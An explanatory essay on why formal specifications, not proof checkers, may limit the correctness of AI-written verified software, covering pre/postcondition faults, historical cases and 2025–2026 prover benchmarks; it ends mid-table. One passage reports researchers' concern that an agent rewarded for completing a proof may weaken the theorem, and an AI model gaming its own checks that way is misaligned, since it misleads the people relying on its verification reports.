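# Specification quality as a limit on AI system correctness: ambiguity, missing requirements and the formalization of intent

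## What is a specification, and what does a checker establish about it?

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. It can be a sentence in English, a set of example inputs with their correct outputs, or logical formulas that a machine can read. A checker is any tool that compares a program with its specification, from a simple test runner to a proof assistant. AI agents now write real-world software and have begun to write proofs about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such a proof shows that a program matches its specification. The specification may still differ from what the user wanted, and several researchers argue that this now limits how correct AI-written software can be.

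### From intent to verdict

The user's intent is everything the user wants the system to do, including requirements the user has not stated or even thought of. The user states some of this in a request. A person or a model turns the request into a formal specification, a coding agent or a programmer writes the program, and the checker compares the program with the specification.

Errors can enter at each step from the user's intent to the program. The user may forget to mention a requirement or word the request ambiguously. The translation into formal language can adopt the wrong reading, drop a condition, or add one that nobody asked for. The program can also contain an ordinary bug, which is the only one of these errors that a checker can catch. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Its proposed remedy,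 "intent formalization", is to turn informal requests into specifications that a machine can check.

A checker's verdict also rests on assumptions. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists what one has to trust in the 123-library proofs: that the theorems capture the intended notion of correctness, that the formal model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones, and that the proof checker works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) gives an example from lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. About 105 million runs on machine-generated inputs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime and a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no proofs.

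One of the main lean-zip theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but on its own it would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged.

### One request, two programs

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from HumanEval, a standard set of Python programming tasks. The task is to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1,2,3,4], while a program that drops every repeated number returns [1,3,4]. The intended answer is [1,3,4], but according to Lahiri, a typical language model writes the program that keeps one copy.

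A postcondition can separate the two. This is a condition on the output, usually relating it to the input, that must hold whenever the program finishes. Lahiri's version for the task author's reading has two parts:

- every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input;
- every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output.

The list [1,2,3,4] fails, because 2 occurs twice in the input, and [1,3,4] passes.

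But [1,1,3,4] also satisfies the condition, and so does [4,3,1], because the condition doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the output or fix the order. In the example from Endres and colleagues, the postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for the keep-one-copy reading is even looser. It requires only that the input and output have the same number of distinct values, so the original list satisfies it with its duplicates still in place. Even on a problem this small, a condition can resolve the ambiguity and still accept unintended outputs.

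### What tests, contracts and proofs establish

Lahiri arranges formal specifications on a range from partial to complete. A single test, such as one that requires the output [1,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4], is at the partial end. A run-time contract is an assertion in the program's own language that the computer evaluates each time the program runs, such as the postcondition above written in Python. Logical contracts are written for verification languages and tools, such as Dafny or Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), and can cover every element of a list of any length.

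Domain-specific languages are at the complete end of the range, where the specification contains enough detail for a compiler to produce the program. In the 3DGen system, AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into one such language, and a verified compiler turns the result into C or Rust code for reading network data. The system has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats. In spec-driven development, coding agents build from English documents, which fall outside the range because no tool can mechanically compare a program with them.

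Property-based testing gives a slightly stronger specification than a single test. The programmer writes a general property, and a tool checks it on thousands of random inputs. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* recommends the method for catching edge cases that both the developer and the model forgot. Its example for sorting is that no element of the result is larger than the next, but a function that always returns an empty list also satisfies this property.

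Checking methods differ in how many inputs they cover. A test run covers the inputs that a person or a random generator tried. Run-time monitoring covers every actual execution, so it can catch a violation on an input nobody foresaw, but only at the moment of failure, and it slows the program somewhat. A proof covers every valid input.

In a Verus contract, the "requires" clause (the precondition) defines which inputs are valid, and the "ensures" clause (the postcondition) defines which outputs are correct for those inputs. Logicians write the combination as {P} C {Q}, meaning that if the input satisfies P and the program C terminates, the output satisfies Q. A proof of this does not establish that P and Q were the right conditions to write down. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about AI-written proofs in general, saying that a checked proof verifies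 only its own model and specification.

### How a request falls short

Studies of flawed programming requests, including *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) and *HumanEvalComm* (2024), use much the same division.

A request is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that call for different behaviour, as "remove duplicates" does. It has a missing requirement if it leaves out behaviour that matters to the user. For example, Larbi and colleagues shorten a request to put a list of integers into a new list in ascending order to a request for "a sorted version" of a list, which omits the sort direction and the instruction to make a new list. A request is contradictory if two of its statements cannot both hold, as when it asks for ascending order but gives an example in which [2,3,1] becomes [3,2,1].

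Underspecification covers both ambiguity and missing requirements, because in both cases several different programs fit the request. If a request contradicts itself, no program fits all of it. The border between ambiguity and a missing requirement is not sharp. A request for "a sorted version" could be said to omit the sort order or to have two readings, ascending and descending. The distinction is still useful because a careful reader can spot an ambiguous phrase in the text, but the text contains no sign of a requirement that the writer never thought of.

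### When is a formal specification faithful?

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents translate programming problems into Verus specifications, defines exactly when a formal specification is faithful. Let R_I be the intended behaviour, the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct output for input x. The valid inputs, written dom(R_I), are those that occur in these pairs. The formal specification defines its own relation, R_F, and is faithful if R_F = R_I.

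The reason for this definition is that a program p is correct when

(x, p(x)) ∈ R_I for every x in dom(R_I),

while a successful verification establishes that

(x, p(x)) ∈ R_F for every x in dom(R_F).

If the two relations are equal, the two statements are the same, but if they differ, a proof of one may give the user little information about the other. Agarwal and colleagues take R_I from the written problem, which is reasonable for programming-contest problems with carefully worded rules. The request "remove duplicates" fits more than one relation, so in that case R_I has to mean the behaviour the user would accept.

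The worked example is a search task. Given a sorted array and a number k, the program should return the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or -1 if k does not occur. Four specifications of this task are wrong, each in a different way.

| What the specification demands | Fault | A case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The array is strictly increasing | Precondition too restrictive | Rejects the valid input [10,20,20,20,30] |
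| The array has the stated length, sorted or not | Precondition too permissive | Accepts the unsorted input [3,2,3] |
| The output is a position where k occurs | Postcondition too restrictive | Rejects -1 for k = 24 in [10,20,20,20,30] |
| The output is -1 if k is absent, otherwise any position where k occurs | Postcondition too permissive | Accepts 3 for k = 20 in the same array, though the leftmost position is 1 |

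An ordinary binary search looks at the middle element, stops if it equals k, and otherwise continues in the half where k could still be. On [10,20,20,20,30] with k = 20, it stops immediately at position 2, but the right answer is 1.

This faulty program passes verification if the postcondition accepts any position where k occurs. It also passes if the postcondition is correct but the precondition requires a strictly increasing array, because no number occurs twice in such an array and any match is therefore the leftmost. The proof is valid, but the program can still return the wrong position for an array with repeated numbers, which the user considers a normal input.

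The remaining two faults are easier to notice because they make the proof fail, and someone has to investigate the failure. If the precondition admits unsorted arrays, even a correct binary search fails to verify because it relies on the order, although a plain scan from left to right would pass. If the postcondition rules out -1, no program that returns an answer can verify, because no answer is acceptable when k is absent. The quickest repair is to add "k occurs in the array" to the precondition. The proof then goes through, but the specification no longer covers an absent k, and the successful proof doesn't reveal the omission.

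### Why a strict precondition is dangerous

A stricter precondition makes a contract weaker, whereas a stricter postcondition makes it stronger. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a precondition admits fewer inputs, a program has fewer cases to get right, so more programs pass. In its example, a function removes the element at index k from an array s, and the correct precondition is k < s.size. If a model writes k < s.size - 1 instead, the contract no longer covers the last element, and a program that mishandles that element still passes verification. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out the extreme case, in which a precondition that is always false admits no input and every program satisfies the contract.

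A verifier that covers a whole program requires each caller to meet the function's precondition, so it flags calls that might pass an excluded input. A run-time contract halts with an error when such an input arrives. Neither helps when unverified code calls the function and nothing evaluates the precondition at run time.

Lim and colleagues describe a practical parallel in the proofs for the 123 libraries, which used existing fuzz harnesses as their specifications. A fuzz harness is a short program that feeds random bytes into a library, typically through one fixed sequence of calls. In an example Lim and colleagues built to show the problem, the harness opens a data source, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof succeeds for every input up to 64 megabytes. If a client instead reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, which the library's rules allow, the library reads 16 bytes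 past the end. No written precondition forbids the second read, but the harness's fixed sequence of calls excludes it from the proof, as a precondition would.

### The trouble with "sound" and "complete"

Most of this literature describes specifications as "sound" and "complete", but papers define the words differently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts no wrong pair of input and output, and complete if it accepts every right pair. The search contract that accepts any position of k is therefore incomplete by Lahiri's definition and unsound by theirs.

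Preconditions add a further twist. Agarwal and colleagues name a fault by what the condition accepts, while Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues name it by which programs get through. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, and *SpecRL* (2026), on training models to write specifications, end up on Lahiri's side. The two faults that let wrong programs pass thus have these names:

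| Source | Precondition rejects a valid input | Postcondition accepts a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | incomplete | unsound |
| Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | unsound | unsound |
| Lahiri, *VeriContest*, *SpecRL* | incomplete | incomplete |

One paper's "completeness" score can therefore measure what another reports as "soundness". The terms "too permissive" and "too restrictive" are clumsier, but they mean the same thing for both kinds of condition. A condition is too permissive if it accepts something the user would reject, and too restrictive if it rejects something the user would accept.

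## Why might the specification, and not the checker, be what limits correctness?

The argument has four steps:

1. A proof establishes that a program meets its formal specification.
2. The user cares about whether it does what the user intended.
3. Even a perfect checker leaves any difference between intent and specification in place.
4. Only the user can say what the user intended, so no tool can find that difference without the user's help.

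If this is right, then as AI systems get better at writing programs and proofs, more of the remaining errors will be in the specification.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, since they follow from what a proof is. They show that an unfaithful specification limits how correct a system can be, but not how strict that limit is or whether real systems are near it. A team with a good specification and buggy code should still focus on the code. Whether the specification is the limiting factor is therefore partly an empirical question. Formally verified systems are a good place to look for an answer, because their developers have already removed most ordinary bugs from the verified parts.

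### Three current versions

Lahiri makes the argument most strongly, calling the validation of specifications the central bottleneck because of step 4. Software testers call any means of telling right answers from wrong ones an "oracle". A specification can serve as the oracle for a program, but only the user can judge whether the specification itself is right.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make proving software correct much less work. In 2009, the operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day per line of C. A model's mistakes do little harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Writing the specification then becomes the hard part, as in Lahiri's account, but Kleppmann sees this as progress because it is much quicker than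 writing a proof by hand. AI could also translate between formal language and English. Kleppmann thinks the loss of subtleties in translation "seems like a manageable risk", but gives no evidence.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, agree that easier proofs move the bottleneck, but they see more work remaining. To verify a queue that several parts of a program use at once, for example, someone must first decide whether to prove memory safety or first-in-first-out order, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations happen in a single step. The proof may also be about a model of the program in another language, and that model may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus are more concerned than Kleppmann about AI-written specifications, because an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

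Much of this disagreement depends on who reads the specification. Kleppmann assumes that reading and writing specifications will still take expertise and careful thought, and the risk may well be manageable when an expert reads a short specification. Lahiri, like Tolmach and Klaus, worries about developers who let a model write everything and review little or none of it.

### Smith and the rising moon

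Critics of program verification raised this problem decades before AI wrote code. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) began their critique with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how someone who proposes a precise definition of logical correctness can show that it matches the intuitive idea. Smith (1985) examined the problem in more detail in *The Limits of Correctness*, starting from a false alarm.

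On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat discounted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith concluded that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so there is no reason to expect they would have included it in a formal specification.

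According to Smith, a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" and considered the word "correctness" "somewhere between misleading and immoral". For example, suppose the specification for a program that factors a number C requires it to return A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C has a valid proof, because the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. If the programmer then excludes 1, the next version can return -1 and -C.

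Smith's other example, a specification for a refrigerator, can be both too loose and too strict. If a buyer specifies only a temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a power limit and a volume, a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens could meet the specification, though the buyer would reject it. The temperature condition is also too strict, because a good refrigerator fails it if someone puts a running toaster inside. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense. A language model can now supply some of that common sense when it drafts a specification, but the checker still uses only what the specification contains.

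Smith also gives a reason to doubt step 4. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and several contracts later a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. It isn't obvious whose intent the program should meet. Even a single user, though the final authority on what they want, can't be relied on to give complete requirements. They can often recognise a wrong result, as the programmer does on seeing 1 and 14, without being able to list in advance everything they would reject.

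### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson stated the relation between a program and the world precisely in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* lists their definitions, which in simplified form are:

- A requirement (R) is a condition that the customer wants to be true of the world.
- A domain assumption (K) is a statement about how the world behaves with or without the machine.
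- A specification (S) is a condition that a programmer can implement directly and that helps to bring about the requirement.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that S has to give the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. The three must satisfy

K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

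For the warning station, R is that the alarm sounds only when missiles are coming. S is that the alarm sounds when the radar receives a certain pattern of echoes, and K is that only missiles cause this pattern. R follows from K and S, but K was false.

A program verifier compares the program with the specification S, and a proof assistant could also check that S and the domain knowledge K together imply the requirements R. Neither tool can establish that K is true of the world or that R is what the customer wants.

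### A valid proof with a false assumption

The same thing can happen to a system with a machine-checked proof. Chapar is a verified key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name, with copies on several servers. It is supposed to be causally consistent, so that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, constructed this failure:

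1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key" and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to the server that client C uses.
4. That server applies the old update again, so "key" goes back to "NA".
5. Client C reads "Reply" and then reads "NA". C can see the reply, but the request has vanished.

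In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement R is causal consistency, the specification S is that a server applies an update when it has applied every update that causally precedes it, and the domain knowledge K is that the network delivers each message exactly once. R follows from K and S. But Chapar's servers sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so K was false. A duplicate of an old update always passes the test in S, because the server has already applied everything before it, and applying it again can overwrite newer data. If UDP loses a message, clients of the receiving server never see that update, and the server may hold back later updates that depend on it.

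Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that their proof guarantees causal consistency if the communication properties in their formal model hold. Some of their suggested repairs, such as replacing UDP or adding acknowledgements, would make those properties hold. Another would weaken the assumption that they hold by modelling messages that arrive out of order.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

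Fonseca and colleagues studied Chapar and two other distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet and Verdi. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing test cases and running the systems under simulated network and disk faults.

| Place | Bugs | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification does not require the server to execute each request exactly once | Wrong programs can pass verification |
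| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed | Two let wrong programs pass, one stopped the prover from running |
| Unverified interface code | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one | Servers crash, hang, lose data or return wrong results |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | | |

The last row is good evidence for verification, since the search for protocol bugs lasted more than eight months. One year of bug reports from four systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs, though most of those systems are also much larger.

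The table seems to give less support to the argument about specifications. Only two of the 16 bugs were in the specification, and neither made the existing servers behave incorrectly. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang.

The number of specification errors depends on what counts as a specification, though. Fonseca and colleagues include assumptions about the environment, such as the network and the file system, and every interface bug was a mismatch between the verified code's assumptions about its environment and how that environment behaved. If a false assumption counts as a specification error, the total could rise from two to 13. That seems fair for Chapar, whose designers relied on behavior their network didn't provide. It is a stretch for Verdi's snapshot bug, where unverified code did two things in the wrong order.

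IronFleet's specification didn't cover duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that recognises them, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about this gap and did not consider it a bug. They had proved a consistency property called linearizability, which, as they understood the term, didn't include executing each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect exactly-once execution from such a library. Verification can't settle this kind of disagreement, because it is about what the specification should require.

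The study also suggests why specification errors did so little damage. A verified component fails only if the program contains an error that the specification or the verifier happens to miss. This coincidence seems rare with careful human developers. But an AI system that misreads a request and writes both the specification and the program from that misreading will tend to make the same error in both. Specification errors may therefore matter more in AI-written software than they did in these three research prototypes, which were all written by people.

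### The WPA2 handshake

The WPA2 security protocol protected most Wi-Fi traffic for many years. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for its core handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on an encryption key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol without guessing the password.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, explain how the attack works. The handshake has four messages. After the third, the device installs the key and sets a counter to 0. Each piece of encrypted data uses the next value of the counter, and the encryption is secure only if it never reuses a value with the same key. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third. An attacker can therefore block the fourth message, so that the device receives the third again, reinstalls the key and resets the counter to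 0. The device then encrypts new data with values it has already used, which lets the attacker decrypt traffic.

The properties in the earlier proofs still held. The key stayed secret, and the attacker couldn't impersonate either side during the handshake. But the proofs didn't model key installation, so they left out the requirement to install the key only once. Vanhoef (2017) also pointed out that researchers had proved the handshake and the encryption protocol secure separately, but not in combination.

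A more detailed model helped where a better proof checker would not have. Cremers and colleagues built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to reproduce the attack, and used it to prove that certain countermeasures block the attack. Informal reasoning had already failed to show which countermeasures work. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own first countermeasures and the one in the official standard.

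WPA2 supports the argument better than the distributed systems do, but it also qualifies step 4, because Vanhoef found the missing requirement without asking users. He was reading one implementation's code and wondered what would happen if it installed the key twice. Once he had found the attack, nobody needed to ask users whether it was acceptable.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The developers of seL4 are unusually open about what they haven't proved, and they published a list of caveats with the code. They proved that the kernel's C code implements an abstract specification. According to the list, they also proved that this specification has three security properties: components can't write data without authority, they can't read data without authority, and they are isolated from one another if properly configured. On some platforms the proofs extend to the binary code, so users don't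 have to trust the compiler.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The hardware has to work as the formal model predicts, and handwritten assembly code has to manage the processor's caches correctly. The proofs also take the boot code for granted. The seL4 developers argue that these gaps reflect the project's limited resources, not a limit of the method. Other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team once verified an earlier version of the boot code.

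But the seL4 developers also acknowledge that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't capture. More proof work can shorten the list of assumptions about code, but it can't address an unstated expectation until somebody notices it and writes it down.

### The other weak links

The main objection to this argument is that the specification is only one of several unverified components. Verification tools also have bugs, as IronFleet's build tool shows. All the critical tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. That fits Kleppmann's confidence in small proof checkers, but a developer who relies on the final "verified" message also depends on the surrounding tools.

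A model can also differ from the code. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that such gaps are common in models written in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, including the models of the databases MongoDB and etcd. One main reason is optimisation. In the coordination service ZooKeeper, several concurrent operations carry out what the protocol treats as one step, so a model of the protocol alone can't reveal bugs that depend on the order of those operations. AI-written models can have the same fault, as the SysMoBench benchmark found for etcd.

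Practitioners therefore test verified systems too. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026) describes an authorization system whose core logic had a formal proof. The team still wrote about 80 property checks by hand to test the assumptions at the boundaries with other software, and fixed the problems these checks found before release.

This reply refutes the claim that specifications are already the main source of failure in verified software. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly claims that errors are at least as common in specifications as in implementations, but the count from the three distributed systems supports this only if it includes false assumptions about the environment. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, goes further, attributing virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. Her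 claim is compatible with the count because software crashes are bugs but usually not accidents.

The argument is stronger as a forecast. Engineers know how to close many of the other gaps. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model mechanically, using a formal definition of the programming language. Fixing a mistake in a translation rule then corrects every model that used the rule. Running the model and the program on the same generated inputs catches some of the remaining differences. If AI makes this work easier, errors in tools and interface code should become rarer.

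The requirements could still fail to match what the user wants, and the assumptions about the outside world could still be false. No user at Thule could have fixed the second problem by explaining what they wanted, because it is not a matter of intent. So the argument is strongest if "specification" includes the domain assumptions and step 4 allows for facts that someone has to learn by observation.

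## Has the limit moved from proving to specifying?

Specifications can become the main limit on correctness only once proofs are easy to produce. In 2025, AI systems still failed to complete most proofs about programs in Lean. By autumn 2026, they could prove nearly everything in several collections of small programs, but they still failed fairly often on larger ones.

### Proof was the weakest step in 2025

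Verina, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, scores three skills separately on 189 programming tasks in Lean. A model writes code from an English description, and the benchmark runs the code on tests. The model also writes a formal specification, which the benchmark tests against a reference specification. Finally, the model receives reference code and its specification and has to prove that the code satisfies the specification. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a specification that passed as faithful for 52.3%, and a valid proof for only 4.9%.

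When Ye and colleagues gave the related model o4-mini Lean's error messages and let it revise each proof up to 64 times, its score rose from 7.4% to 22.2% on the easier tasks and from 1.2% to 6.2% on the harder ones.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Vericoding is the paper's term for writing code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model mainly supplies hints, such as conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the model has to construct much more of the proof itself.

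*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports the best single model's Lean score as 17.9%, so the 27% evidently pools the successes of several models. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the tasks behind these figures are rudimentary and that the tasks differ between languages. One success may require only that a program never reads outside an array, while another requires full correctness.

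DafnyBench is a better guide to the trend because its tasks stayed the same. In each task, a model has to restore the proof hints that were removed from a Dafny program. Claude 3 Opus scored 67.8% in the original study. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best model in a later run, and about 96% for all the models together.

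### Aristotle's 23 disproofs

*Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, December 2025) reports that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, settled 183 of Verina's 189 proof tasks. It proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23. Each disproof gives an input for which the benchmark's code violates its own specification.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* works through one of them. The function should return the k most frequent numbers in a list. For [4,1,2,1,4] and k = 2, those are 4 and 1, which both occur twice. The postcondition requires equally frequent numbers to be returned in the order they first appear in the list, so the output must be [4,1]. The reference code doesn't produce that order.

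The announcement first describes this result as a proof that the algorithm has a bug and later as a mistake in the postcondition. The counterexample fits both descriptions, so somebody has to decide whether the order of tied numbers matters.

Harmonic doesn't classify the other 22. Zhao and colleagues cite the announcement as evidence of specification errors in 10% of Verina. The announcement doesn't establish that figure, but other results suggest that many of the faults are in the specifications. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote their own code for each Verina task or proved that no code could satisfy the specification. All but one of the models proved 12 specifications impossible to satisfy. Bugs in the reference code can't explain those 12, which could account for about half of Aristotle's 23. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports six faulty Verina tasks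 found in a separate trial: two with wrong specification logic, two with missing preconditions and two with bugs in the code.

At least two of Verina's creators had inspected each task, and each specification had passed its tests, but the provers still found faults.

### Half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong

Sosso and colleagues mainly study CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval. For each task, a model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must also write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

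Sosso and colleagues ran three newer agents on the CLEVER benchmark, including Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The best completed 59 tasks under CLEVER's own rules. Most of the remaining failures came from problems in the benchmark. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80, the author had made a slip in Lean. The most common was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Suppose the condition should be "if the list isn't empty, then the result is its largest element". Written with "and", it rejects every result for an empty list. Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the English description. On 13 other tasks the reference was sound, but the agents never matched it because the description also allowed another reasonable reading.

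The agents did far better when they could use any defensible specification of their own. With that freedom, Claude Code wrote a specification, a program and a valid proof for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks (96.2%). This is strong evidence about the proofs, which Lean checked, but weaker evidence about the specifications, because the agents themselves judged which ones were defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

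The audit also shows that a successful proof reveals little about whether the specification is right. Claude tried to write and verify programs for all 81 tasks with a faulty reference or helper definition. It reported a fault in 44 of them, but in 34 it produced a program and a valid proof that the program met the faulty specification. Comparing two separately written specifications exposed many more of the errors than trying to prove a program correct.

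### Why other studies found proofs scarce

Two other studies seem to contradict this progress. Zhao and colleagues tested models on 77 textbook algorithms, such as red-black trees and maximum flow. The correctness of these algorithms depends on properties of a whole data structure, which are harder to prove than facts about one step. With 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of the algorithms in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

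In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues asked models to write code for Verina's specifications. If the code passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and then up to 50 to prove it wrong. The code passed the tests but neither proof succeeded for 59.8% of all Opus 4.6 outputs and 53.4% of all GPT-5.1 outputs. Neither model proved any of its code wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproven programs are probably correct, so the study mainly measures how often a model could prove its own code correct.

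Differences in tools and token limits explain much of the conflict. In that study, a model saw Lean's error messages, but its replies were limited to 4,096 tokens. An agent such as Claude Code can also search Lean's library, inspect a half-finished proof and test one step at a time. In their earlier trial on Verina, Sosso and colleagues gave such tools to the older Opus 4.5, and it proved far more than Opus 4.6 did without them.

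The tasks differed, since Opus 4.5 worked on reference code and Opus 4.6 on code it had written itself. But in *P³* (2026), Opus 4.7 also wrote its own programs, with Lean tools, and still proved about seven in ten. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built EasyProver at Amazon and describe it in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. It runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 in parallel. By October, it had settled every Verina task and all 77 of the textbook algorithms, by proof or refutation.

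| Source | Model and budget | Task | Result on Verina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | o3, one attempt | Prove reference code | 4.9% proved |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | Opus 4.6, 50 short attempts | Write code and prove it | 15.3% proved |
| Sosso and colleagues | Opus 4.5 with Lean tools, three attempts | Prove reference code | 136 of 183 sound tasks proved |
| *P³* | Opus 4.7 with Lean tools | Write code and prove it | 68.3% to 74.6% proved |
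| Harmonic | Aristotle | Prove or refute | 160 proved, 23 refuted |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Fable 5, many agents | Prove or refute | All 189 settled |

### From 14% to every theorem

The fastest change came on VeriContest, the collection of about a thousand contest problems in Rust. In VeriContest's own results, reported in May 2026, GPT-5.5 got 92% of the programs, 48% of the specifications and 14% of the proofs right at the first attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

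Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that sells verification, and their setup was more generous than the original. Their agents proved the theorems in Lean instead of Verus and could revise each proof many times, so they also ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 of these on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but revision made a large difference.

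Better models may well raise the 48% for specifications too. But they can't do it simply by revising until a checker accepts the answer, because no checker can compare a specification with the user's intent.

All of these proof tasks also start from a finished specification. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their result applies to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

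### Larger programs are still hard to prove

In November 2026, Li and Wang tested agents on 159 Rust programs with human-written specifications. Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of them with a limit of 100 tool calls per program, while Opus 4.5 proved 3.8%. Opus 5.5 proved 89.2% of the smaller programs but only half of the larger ones, which average 289 lines. Some of these proofs treat the computer's rounded decimal numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding errors.

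EasyProver had similar trouble with new material. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI agent write statements about Rust programs and gave the prover 30 minutes for each. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Some of the unproved statements may be false, so its success rate on true statements could be higher.

Whole repositories are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) asked agents to write and verify the code of 43 software repositories, with 90 minutes for each. GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 repositories. The specifications it couldn't prove tended to depend on facts that must hold across the whole repository, which it hadn't discovered.

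Single proofs inside an existing repository are easier. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 out of 100 such tasks. So the limit has largely moved from proving to specifying for small programs with a given specification, but proof was still an obstacle for larger ones in the second half of 2026.

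### What verified programs still got wrong

If specifications now limit correctness, verified programs should fail in ways their specifications didn't rule out. *AxDafny* (2026) tests this directly. Its agent wrote verified Dafny programs for competitive-programming problems, and the researchers translated the programs into Python and ran the contests' original tests on them.

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Used too much memory | Wrong answer |
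|---|---|---|---|---|---|
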